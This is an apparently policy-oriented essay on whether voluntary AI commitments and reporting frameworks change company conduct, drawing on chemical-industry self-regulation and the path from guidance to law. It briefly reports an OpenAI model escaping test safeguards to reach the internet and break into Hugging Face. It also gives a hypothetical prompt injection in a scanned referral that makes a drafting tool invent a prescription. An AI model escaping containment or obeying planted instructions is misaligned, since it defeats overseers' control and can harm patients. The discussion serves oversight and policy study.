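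Incident reporting has a similar problem. According to *Media Monitor*, the Australian government said that OpenAI took 84 days to notify it of a breach of the country's national health-care system. The Hiroshima code recommends that developers share information about incidents with governments but sets no deadline, so a delay that a health minister would surely consider far too long doesn't violate it.

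The White House pledge required companies to reward outsiders who report flaws, and OpenAI had passed both tests because it had the right programmes. In 2026, researchers from the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. The company at first questioned their methods, and its security chief criticised them in a shared chat channel, 凤凰网 reports. The security chief later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. Another team reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations, and said its report waited in the official programme until a team member contacted friends at the company. OpenAI fixed that flaw and paid $500. It kept its promise in both cases, since it had promised a reward scheme, but researchers who have to go through friends to get a reply may not report the next flaw they find.

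By contrast, OpenAI's old score of zero on insider threats now looks better founded. In October 2026, the company disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Some staff had been raising concerns about its security practices since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, according to five people quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI says it keeps its sensitive systems protected, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026). The score showed only that OpenAI had published nothing about a programme to detect insider threats. The company may well have had one, but outsiders had no way to know, even after it signed the pledge.

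OpenAI's behaviour after the break-in is the best evidence that companies keep their promises. In September it disclosed that a model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found earlier cases nobody had noticed. It then paused training of its most advanced models and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns, 凤凰网 reports. According to *Media Monitor*, training was to resume only once the company was confident in additional safeguards. The Seoul companies promised to hold back a finished model if it proved too dangerous, and sceptics expect companies to break that promise more than any other. But OpenAI held back its model in the middle of a public scandal, when releasing it might have harmed the company more.

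## What public reporting has shown

Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face break-in came from journalists and OpenAI after the event. Governments can also regularly ask developers how they manage risk before anything goes wrong. Since February 2025, the OECD has collected and published companies' reports on how they apply the G7's Hiroshima code, and it calls this reporting framework the only global one of its kind (OECD, 2026). The case for voluntary guidance depends partly on reports like these, because outsiders can't respond to a breach unless they know about it.

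### What a company fills in

The OECD built its questionnaire around the code's eleven actions. The first version, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from risk assessment and security to the labelling of AI-generated content. A few needed only a yes or no. Most were broad, such as how a company defines different types of risk, and a company could answer them in a sentence or several pages. The OECD raised economic disruption in a question about research or investment to reduce socio-economic and environmental risks, though a company could answer it by naming a research project.

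At the end, the company ticks a box to confirm that its answers are accurate. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff then check that the company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD can privately ask for supporting information, and it can delist a company that gave false information or acted inconsistently with its report. But someone else would probably have to discover the problem first, and delisting only removes the company from a web page.

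It is less clear who reads the reports. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied the first round of reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think-tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They surveyed the AI community and received 110 replies. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. These were people in the AI community, recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so a hospital manager choosing software has probably never heard of the framework.

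### Who has reported

By 30 November 2026 the OECD's register held 60 reports from 44 organisations.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** |

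No French organisation reported in 2025, although the OECD had launched the framework at that year's Paris summit. Ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency, so government encouragement may make a difference. No British, Italian or Chinese organisation has reported in either year, though Britain and Italy belong to the G7.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each reported twice, while Meta, xAI and Mistral have never reported. Although the code is about the most advanced AI systems, the register also includes a Korean preparatory school, the Paris transport operator RATP and several very small consultancies.

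The OECD requires a new report at least every twelve months, but nine of the 25 organisations from the first round, including Amazon, did not file another in 2026. In May 2026, more than 50 organisations pledged to complete a report on the OECD's new form, according to a list from the OECD (2026). About 20 had done so six months later. Amazon and Mistral were among those that had not, though they had not promised a date and may still report.

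### Reading Anthropic's report

If the letter firm were choosing a new model host, it could read Anthropic's ten-page *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). In it, Anthropic says that all its staff hear about the company's safety policy when they join, that it has signed an agreement to share information about threats with other frontier developers, and that it publishes a document on each new model's tests and limits when it releases the model. The last statement is useful because the firm can check it.

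Of Anthropic's 39 answers to the OECD, 33 do little more than refer the reader to other pages on the company's website. For instance, when the OECD asked whether companies had a programme to detect insider threats, Anthropic replied with the name of a section of its website, "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". The answer is presumably yes, but readers have to visit the website to learn what the safeguards are. Anthropic can also rewrite that page at any time, so someone who follows the reference in 2026 may not find what the company had published in April 2025.

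Anthropic has a reasonable excuse, since its many overlapping promises would otherwise require it to describe the same practices several times. Its *Voluntary Commitments* page lists a single certificate for its AI management system under four different pledges. Still, the OECD would mainly have checked that the 33 answers were there and that any links worked.

OpenAI disclosed much more. In its 30-page *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company said that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had examined GPT-4o before its release. It also said that it did certain types of testing in secure environments with restricted access, logging and monitoring.

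About a year later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The company's answer was about earlier models and may well have been accurate when written. But readers could not tell from it how hard the environments were to escape, or whether the monitoring covered every test. The letter firm would have learned more about the company's plans from OpenAI's report than from Anthropic's, but not much more about whether those plans would work.

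### What the reviewers found

The OECD's own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered twenty organisations from the first round. In a statement about it, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated methods of evaluating and reducing risks. These claims are plausible, but they rest on unverified answers that companies volunteered. The OECD also had only one round of reports, so it couldn't compare them with earlier ones to check whether the methods had become more sophisticated.

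In a separate summary, *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*, the OECD conceded that comparability between the reports was "sometimes limited". Bogen and colleagues, who read 24 of them, give several reasons. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. The reports also ranged from 9 pages to Microsoft's 60.

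Some of this was the companies' choice. Bogen and colleagues suggest that developers under heavy public scrutiny may give less detail than they could and rely on policies and model documents they have already published. Participants in earlier interviews had objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports. A ranking would benefit companies with good practices, but a company that expects to come last has good reason to prefer long prose reports.

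Reporting might also change a company's internal practices, because someone has to find out what the company does before describing it. Bogen and colleagues think reporting can help a company find gaps and settle who is responsible for what. They asked companies that had reported whether doing so had led them to change internal policies, but they give no figures for the answers.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all filed reports and also donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. Any influence from those ties would more likely have made the study kinder to the companies, so they give little reason to doubt its criticisms.

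### The second version

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. A company now begins by stating whether it develops models, builds applications or uses other people's systems, and the OECD marks which questions are meant for each role. Many of the open questions are now tick-box lists, and there are new questions about AI agents. These changes should make the reports easier to compare and easier for small companies to write.

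The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* also deals with severe risks more directly than the first version did. A company has to explain how it decides that a severe risk is unreasonable or, if it has no formal thresholds, how it assesses such risks. It also has to describe who can approve a release and what evidence they need. The form has fields for red-teaming by outsiders and for restrictions on test systems' internet access. Information from OpenAI about those restrictions would have been useful before the break-in.

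A company can tick a box on the OECD questionnaire to report outside red-teaming without saying which models the outsiders tested or what they found. Companies don't have to give examples of situations in which a model could pose an intolerable risk, although those that signed the Seoul commitments promised to include such examples in their safety frameworks. The OECD still does not verify the content. Because the questions have changed, it is harder to tell whether a company that reported in both years has improved.

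### What the largest companies acknowledge

The Hiroshima reports come only from organisations that chose to write one. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) avoids this self-selection by sampling from a list of the world's largest listed companies. It covers the top 100 by market value and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900, and uses 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model searched the documents for passages that acknowledged any of the 24 AI risks the MIT AI Risk Initiative used in its count of governance documents, and people checked the results. A company was counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

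Even by this lenient standard, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risks. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none (95% confidence interval: 54% to 70%). The table gives results for some of the risks.

| Risk | Acknowledged by the 100 largest | By the 1,000 largest (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 35% | 16.1% |
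| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in their security | 15% | 2.4% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3.0% |
| AI misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Concentration of power | 0% | 0% |

Almost half of the American federal documents mention the security of AI systems, but it ranks only tenth among the risks mentioned by the 100 largest companies. The companies mention unemployment about as rarely as the federal government does. They also don't mention a risk more often when experts consider it more severe. None of the 100 acknowledged the danger that developers will race one another at the expense of safety, which the 272 experts placed among the five most severe risks.

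Thirteen of the 100 companies develop general-purpose models, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of these (85%) acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against human goals or values. Part of the gap may be because discrimination is an older concern that companies' lawyers already know from employment and lending.

The sample leaves out developers not listed on a stock exchange in December 2025, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. That probably makes developers look less interested in misalignment than they are. In its Hiroshima report, for example, OpenAI mentioned outside tests of whether a model would scheme. But even if both companies acknowledged misalignment, the figure would rise only to four out of fifteen, or 27%.

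As with the White House scores, a company that reports nothing may still be acting to reduce risks, and one that writes about a risk may be doing nothing to reduce it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one measure to reduce AI risks, but only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 listed risks. At least three companies therefore described a precaution without acknowledging any of those risks.

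Saeri and colleagues planned to match each measure to the risk it addressed, but gave up because companies seldom provided enough detail. A bank might tell shareholders that it has a committee on responsible AI, for example, without saying which risks the committee addresses.

### The comparison with carbon emissions

Saeri and colleagues think that AI disclosure is at an early stage and could develop as climate reporting did. Companies at first reported their emissions inconsistently. Researchers collected and compared the reports, an international task force recommended a common framework in 2017, and mandatory standards now incorporate it. If AI disclosure follows the same course, even poor Hiroshima reports could be useful, because they give researchers something to compare and regulators an initial set of questions to ask.

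UK listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after they had to disclose them in their annual reports, according to a 2021 study by Downar and colleagues that Saeri and colleagues cite. The comparison with peers matters because emissions might have been falling across Europe anyway. The result suggests that a duty to publish can change what companies do, even without new limits on their conduct.

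That is a good argument for compulsory reporting on AI, but it is little evidence about voluntary reporting. Companies could already publish their emissions before the rule, and their European peers presumably could too, so the 8% change after reporting became compulsory measures what compulsion added. The study also doesn't show that a voluntary stage has to come first, since the British rule took effect in 2013, four years before the task force recommended its framework.

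Mandatory reporting might matter partly because it includes companies that would rather not report. Under a voluntary system, a manufacturer with embarrassing emissions can leave them out of its report. Meta and xAI have not filed a Hiroshima report, and they don't seem to have faced any consequences.

Emissions are also much easier to compare than AI safety practices. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere, and anyone can see whether a company emitted more than last year. If governments made the Hiroshima questionnaire compulsory as it stands, every developer would have to describe its red-teaming, but many could probably do so without changing how they do it. Closer equivalents to emissions would be the number of serious incidents in a year and the number of days the company took to tell the people affected. The public already knows one such figure, OpenAI's delay in notifying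 Australia, but only because the Australian government disclosed it.

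## Whether companies would have acted the same way anyway

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* ranks OpenAI first for compliance with the 2023 pledge, but the company might have taken all of the same steps without the pledge, or very few of them.

Good scores among signatories are weak evidence that the guidance changed their behavior, because companies that were already careful find it easiest to sign and may well sign first. Economists call this the selection problem.

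### Early signatories and forum members

The seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 passed 69% of the tests on average, and the eight that signed in September passed 45%. The gap is wider between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in July 2023. Its six members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

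The forum may have caused part of that 34-point gap. It publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments, and companies that meet regularly can copy one another. Members also got some credit just for belonging, since one of the 30 tests was whether a company takes part in a body that shares information about risks. But that test can explain only about three points of the gap.

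Existing differences between the companies explain the scores equally well. The forum's members include some of the richest AI developers, which can afford safety teams and staff to write about their work. The researchers suspect that the July group's practices already matched the pledge more closely, since the September group also had more than 15 months to publish its evidence.

Early signing and forum membership are also hard to separate, because six of the seven July signatories are the forum's six members. The seventh, Inflection AI, passed only 37% of the tests. One company is weak evidence, but its result counts against both the view that signing early made companies careful and the view that only careful companies sign early.

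### Comparing changes

Researchers could test this better by scoring companies on a list of recommended practices before and after a summit where some of them sign a text, then comparing how much the signers and non-signers changed.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Non-signatories | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Gap between the groups | 20 points | 30 points | 10 points |

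The signatories improved by 30 points, while the non-signatories improved by 20 without signing anything, perhaps because customers had started asking questions. If the signatories would also have improved by 20 points anyway, the effect of the text is 10 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Looking only at the signatories would put the effect at 30 points, as would comparing the two groups only after the summit.

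The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that both groups would have doubled their scores without the text. The signatories would then have reached 80%, and since they reached only 70%, the estimated effect is minus 10 points. Researchers can check how the two groups' scores changed in earlier years to judge which assumption is more believable. They also have to consider whether the text affected the non-signatories. If the summit prompted hospitals to question all their suppliers about testing, companies that never signed would improve too, and the comparison would understate the effect.

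There are hardly any frontier AI companies for a comparison between those that signed and those that did not. Only twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, and they include most of the large Western developers. DeepSeek did not sign at Seoul, but it was one of seventeen Chinese companies that later signed domestic commitments, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strongly similar to the Seoul text.

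Researchers also mainly see what companies publish. A company that signs a text may start describing precautions it has taken for years, and its score would rise even though its conduct had not changed.

The same practices then began to appear in law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and the EU's code of practice calls for measurable levels of risk, as METR noted in December 2025. A company that publishes a framework now may be doing so only because the law requires it.

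Nobody seems to have published a study of AI companies that compares changes among signatories and non-signatories in this way. The remaining evidence on AI comes from the timing of companies' actions and from what they say about their motives.

### Frameworks before and after Seoul

Three of the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had detailed safety policies when they signed, according to METR. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, points out that the commitments drew on those policies. The commitments therefore can't be the reason these three companies adopted safety policies, and at most gave the companies a reason to keep them.

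The timing is stronger evidence that the Seoul commitments influenced the other companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks published or announced, more than half of them in 2025. METR had already counted twelve by March, so about seven must have appeared in the first three months of 2025, around the February deadline. Companies acting independently would be unlikely to finish such similar documents at the same time. The EU was drafting its code in the same period, which gave companies another reason to write frameworks but doesn't explain why so many finished around February.

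Seoul therefore probably caused some companies to publish a framework, or at least to publish it sooner. The effect is modest, because a company can write down tests that it already runs. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories published a framework, despite the deadline. A dated list of the dangerous-capability tests that each company ran before and after May 2024 would be far better evidence of Seoul's effect than the frameworks are.

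Interviews with companies that report on the Hiroshima code offer some evidence about their motives. *Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes five audiences that companies had in mind, including regulators whose rules they hoped to influence, business customers and their own employees. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says participants also reported several internal benefits. But these are mostly reasons for filing a report, and a company that has just filed one is unlikely to say it was pointless. Stronger evidence would be engineers naming a test they ran, or a release they delayed, because of the code.

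### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers much better evidence, because American factories have had to report their toxic releases to the government since 1987, whether or not their owners belong to a voluntary programme.

During the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and required all its members to adopt it. But each company set its own targets, so it could have met the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. The AI companies that made the Seoul commitments likewise set their own thresholds.

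Chief executives signed a yearly assessment of their own company's progress, which no outsider had to verify. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so by 2000, when King and Lenox published the first large test of the programme, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. A member of the association's board said its approach was gentle, with no force behind it.

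King and Lenox used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. In 1990, 130 of the firms were members. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

Total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but the association's members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler calculations members improved more slowly, though that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between firms. The researchers were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, and more confident that it had not helped its members improve.

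Unexpectedly, the companies that joined Responsible Care polluted more than their peers when the programme began, probably because companies with a poor record gain most from a respectable label. The rest of the industry began to improve faster after 1990, while members carried on at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care did some good, but comparing members with non-members would make it look like a failure.

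Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, doubted that King and Lenox had dealt with selection properly, because King and Lenox's more careful calculation relied on the few plants whose membership changed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for plants that had joined for reasons unrelated to their own pollution. Dow Chemical, for example, might join because its plant in New Jersey faces local pressure, which also makes its plant in Louisiana a member. They therefore predicted each plant's membership from the characteristics of the firm's other plants.

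The data covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee relative to comparable plants outside the programme. In several versions of the calculation, members' toxic air pollution rose by 7–9% relative to the others. The average plant was cutting its toxic air pollution by 6% a year, so joining would have set a plant back by roughly a year.

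The industry answered Lenox's criticism by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed third-party certification, the reform that critics had wanted. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

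This is discouraging for people who expect outside audits to fix voluntary AI commitments. One possible reason is that a company can have an excellent management system on paper and still run a dirty factory. Similarly, an auditor who checks only that an AI developer has a process for testing its models could miss that the testing is poor in practice.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. EPA's *The 33/50 Program* explains that these were national goals and that each company set its own. About 1,300 companies joined. The country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

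Part of that success had other causes. More than a quarter of the reduction came in 1991 or earlier, although the programme only began that year. Two of the chemicals damage the ozone layer, and an international treaty was already phasing them out. Releases of those two fell by 86%, compared with 40% for the other fifteen.

Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, still found an effect after allowing for these trends. Across 12,463 facilities, participants cut their releases at a yearly rate 35% higher than non-participants did. If non-participants were cutting by 10% a year, for example, participants would have cut by 13.5%. After four years, non-participants' releases would be down by 34% and participants' by 44%. The effect extended to the fifteen chemicals that the ozone treaty did not cover.

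Facilities that joined in the first year made the largest cuts, and those that joined later did not cut significantly more than non-participants. Bi and Khanna had expected this, partly because the EPA first invited the biggest polluters, which had reputations to repair, while latecomers could benefit from the programme's good name without doing much. The White House scores show the same pattern, with early joiners doing best.

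Vidovic and Neha Khanna (not Madhu Khanna, who worked with Bi) reached the opposite conclusion in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (2011). They studied 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined, comparing the facilities that had made their own commitment with those that hadn't. Releases fell, but for reasons that seemed unrelated to a facility's commitment.

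Both studies could be right. A company got the EPA's certificates and publicity even if only one of its facilities took part. If its chief executive then ordered cuts at every factory, comparing those factories would show no effect, even though the programme had worked. Vidovic and Khanna's design suits their question, which was what a promise achieves when it brings no reward. Bi and Khanna also included facilities whose owners had stayed out of the programme, so they could detect a company-wide effect.

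Earlier studies also had conflicting results. In one, the benefit disappeared once the researchers accounted for reductions that companies had made before the programme. Bi and Khanna reviewed this work and concluded that 33/50 reduced releases in at least some industries, which seems a fair reading.

### What went with real change

| Programme | Who checked | What a laggard risked | What researchers found |
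|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The company itself | Expulsion in theory | No benefit to members' emissions, possibly some harm |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside certifiers | Loss of certification | No discernible effect of certification |
| 33/50 | Anyone, through compulsory data on releases | No formal penalty | Disputed, with some evidence of real cuts |
| US nuclear power industry | An industry institute, backed by a regulator | A shutdown order | Reported success, without a comparison group |

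The evidence is strongest for government pressure. Innes and Sam (2008) concluded that the voluntary 33/50 programme reduced pollution, and that companies joined because they expected regulators to watch them less closely in return. A regulator can offer that reward only if it has the power to inspect companies, so the programme seems to have worked partly because of binding law.

Nuclear power is the strongest example of that arrangement. After studying the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the scholar Joseph Rees called it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. But this is a case study of one industry, and nobody knows how safe the plants would have been without the institute.

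Expelling members remains largely untested, since the chemical industry association never did so during the period King and Lenox studied. Outside checks may work only when they measure what companies promised to do and someone can act on the results. The 33/50 data covered releases of the chemicals that companies had promised to reduce. No AI guidance text comes with a similar compulsory public record.

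### Where the comparison with AI fails

The chemical industry's record is only a partial guide to how AI developers will behave. Responsible Care attracted the worse polluters, so simply comparing members with non-members made the programme look less effective than it was. If careful AI developers sign first, the same comparison will make the AI guidance look more effective than it is. The chemical code was also written by a trade association trying to rescue its industry's reputation, whereas governments helped write most of the AI texts and could ask for things the companies would rather avoid.

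Pollution also happens every day, so researchers can see whether it falls from year to year. The harm that the Seoul companies promised to prevent might never occur, or occur only once. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure because accidents are rare and are poor indicators of a firm's performance. For AI developers, researchers would have to study precautions and near misses, which companies can more easily hide.

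The nuclear industry is closer to frontier AI because it has few companies and its accidents are rare but terrible. However, regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so a plant that closed for repairs did not lose customers to competitors, as an AI developer that delays a model might. This makes the nuclear institute's success harder to repeat in AI, even if a government gave an AI regulator the same power to order a shutdown.

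Only guidance on frontier models has too few companies to compare. Thousands of firms resemble the one that sells hospitals its letter-drafting tool, and a cyber-security agency could test its guidelines on them. It could recruit 1,000 firms willing to have their products attacked, then give a random 500 of them the guidelines and a day of help. A year later, it would plant hidden instructions in test records at all 1,000 firms and count how many reached the finished letters in each group. Random selection would make careful firms about equally common in both groups. The trial would cost far less than a summit, but it could not predict whether a frontier developer would hold back its best model.

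## Whether voluntary texts lead to law or delay it

A voluntary text can matter even if it changes no company's conduct, because a legislature may later copy it. Safety frameworks look like an example. Sixteen companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish them, and in September 2025 California required the largest developers to do so. But two texts can be similar because both drew on a third. Showing that legislators borrowed from guidance requires finding its particular wording in the law, or a drafter who names it as a source, and checking that the dates fit.

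### From Seoul to Brussels and Sacramento

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot be the origin of the Act's duties on developers. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them adversarially, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. It presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though a developer can contest that.

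The Act left the details to a code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Seoul's influence is more likely here. The Act told the code's drafters to take international approaches into account, and twelve companies had published frameworks by then. In the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety chapter's first commitment is to adopt a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework". The code is similar enough to the companies' policies that METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, combines them, drawing mainly on the code and partly on what the policies have in common. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI had written such policies in 2023, so the drafters could have taken the idea directly from those companies.

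California's law, Senate Bill 53, followed an earlier bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, three months before Seoul. That bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, then signed Wiener's milder second bill a year later. Seoul probably prompted several companies to publish frameworks, which may have made the second bill easier to pass. A bill will probably meet less resistance if it requires what most large companies already do. In the law's findings, the legislature noted that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough.

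California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure President Biden used in an executive order of October 2023 that required developers to report their safety tests to the government. The summit texts contain no such figure, so this part of the law descends from a binding order. Three months before the order, companies had promised the White House that they would red-team their models. The order made this voluntary practice partly compulsory for about fifteen months, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

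| | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
| Framework | Publish one | Adopt one and give it to the EU's AI Office | Publish one and follow it |
| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company | The company |
| If the risk stays too high | Do not develop or deploy | Do not proceed | Do what the company's own framework prescribes |
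| Penalty | None | Fines for breaching the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

California therefore turned the promise to publish into law, but not the promise to hold back a dangerous model. The law does not require a developer to pause if its framework includes no pause. All three texts also let companies set their own thresholds.

The EU code is still voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. New models had to comply from 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to demand information or recall a model were due to start a year later. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the Act.

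Signing the code also gives a company limited legal protection. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, the survey of 101 instruments published in August 2026, the Act presumes compliance only when a company follows a harmonised standard, and nobody has finished one for general-purpose models. The EU has since removed the Commission's power to make a code valid for everyone. The most detailed safety rules for models in any of the twenty jurisdictions therefore apply only to the companies that accepted them.

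The code could still affect developers elsewhere. When the code came out, CSET suggested that its safety chapter might shape expectations around the world. The survey describes a dispute about this. A company could sell the same model everywhere and prepare the full documentation only for Europe, in which case other countries would gain little. But many of the code's safety measures change the model itself, and making a different model for each market would be expensive.

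If summit texts easily became law, it should have happened in South Korea, whose government co-hosted the Seoul summit and passed an AI law seven months later. The law gives developers binding duties to assess and manage risk. But the survey found that it doesn't mention any catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control, although such risks were the main reason for the Seoul commitments.

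### How the security guidelines became a standard

The 2023 security guidelines are a clearer case of borrowing. In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, and said that it built on them. The wording confirms this. A law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines*, lists the guidelines' recommendations, and five of the code's thirteen principles have practically the same headings, including "Identify, track and protect your assets" and "Document your data, models and prompts".

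The British government added topics such as the safe disposal of data and models, and made the wording firmer. The agencies had described a provider that already knows where its assets are, while the British code says that developers "shall" keep an inventory of them. ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted the thirteen principles as a technical specification in April 2025 and had turned them into a full European standard, EN 304 223, by early 2026.

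None of this is law, and a company can ignore both the British code and the European standard without a penalty. Following the standard would create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if the Commission listed it for that purpose in the EU's Official Journal. But the standard might affect the fifteen-person firm that sells hospitals its letter-drafting tool, because a hospital's lawyers could easily write "complies with EN 304 223" into a contract and ask to see the inventory. They would hesitate to write "follows the 2023 guidelines", because the guidelines are mostly general advice.

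### How a text can bind without a statute

Contracts are one way to make guidance compulsory. Japan has no binding AI law that covers general-purpose models, but its 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires government suppliers to complete check sheets on testing. Officials verify a system before release and again after a major change of model. In Australia, New South Wales requires its agencies to use a framework for assessing whether a system can be shut down without resisting. The framework also covers signs of deception, which few binding laws address.

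A supplier can avoid these terms by not selling to the government. The letter firm couldn't afford that, since public hospitals may be most of its market. A frontier developer probably could, unless several large governments set the same terms.

Voluntary texts could also affect how regulators and courts apply existing law. Many American laws require companies to use "reasonable" or "appropriate" security without defining it. Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that regulators might use the 2023 guidelines as a baseline for what is reasonable for AI. A court could do the same in a negligence case when deciding whether a company took as much care as a sensible company would have.

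Suppose a hidden instruction in a scanned referral makes the letter firm's tool invent an opioid prescription, and a patient comes to harm. The patient's lawyer could show the court that cyber-security agencies from eighteen countries had published guidelines warning of such attacks and advising how to limit the damage. The firm would gain little by saying that the guidelines were voluntary or that nobody in the office had read them. A firm that had followed them could use them in its defence.

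So far, this is a law firm's prediction about how regulators might act. It works much better for security than for catastrophic risk. A court could use the agencies' fairly detailed description of prompt injection to decide what a careful company would do about it. The court would learn much less from a summit text in which governments asked developers to do whatever was "appropriate", and a lawsuit after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent the harm.

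The third route is a regulator's informal power over the companies it supervises. An expert on Japan interviewed for the survey said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert cited guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers on national-security grounds, which named no supplier, though everyone understood which one the ministry meant. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's 2026 guidance on AI is formally soft law, but a licensed bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. The guidance calls for a yearly outside review of the cyber-security of a bank's AI suppliers.

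In a milder case, described by an expert on Chile, the national consumer agency recommended that companies tell customers when they are dealing with AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. This is one of the few reports of a voluntary AI text being followed by a visible change in what companies do, but it comes from one person, and other pressures may have contributed.

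All three accounts come from interviews or expert reviews. The researchers coded what the documents require and did not observe what companies do, so they can't say how common this kind of obedience is. Their figures suggest it is unusual. Of 181 recommendations in the twenty jurisdictions, only 32 came from a body that could act against a company that neither complied nor explained why. More than half had no backing except the issuer's authority to publish them.

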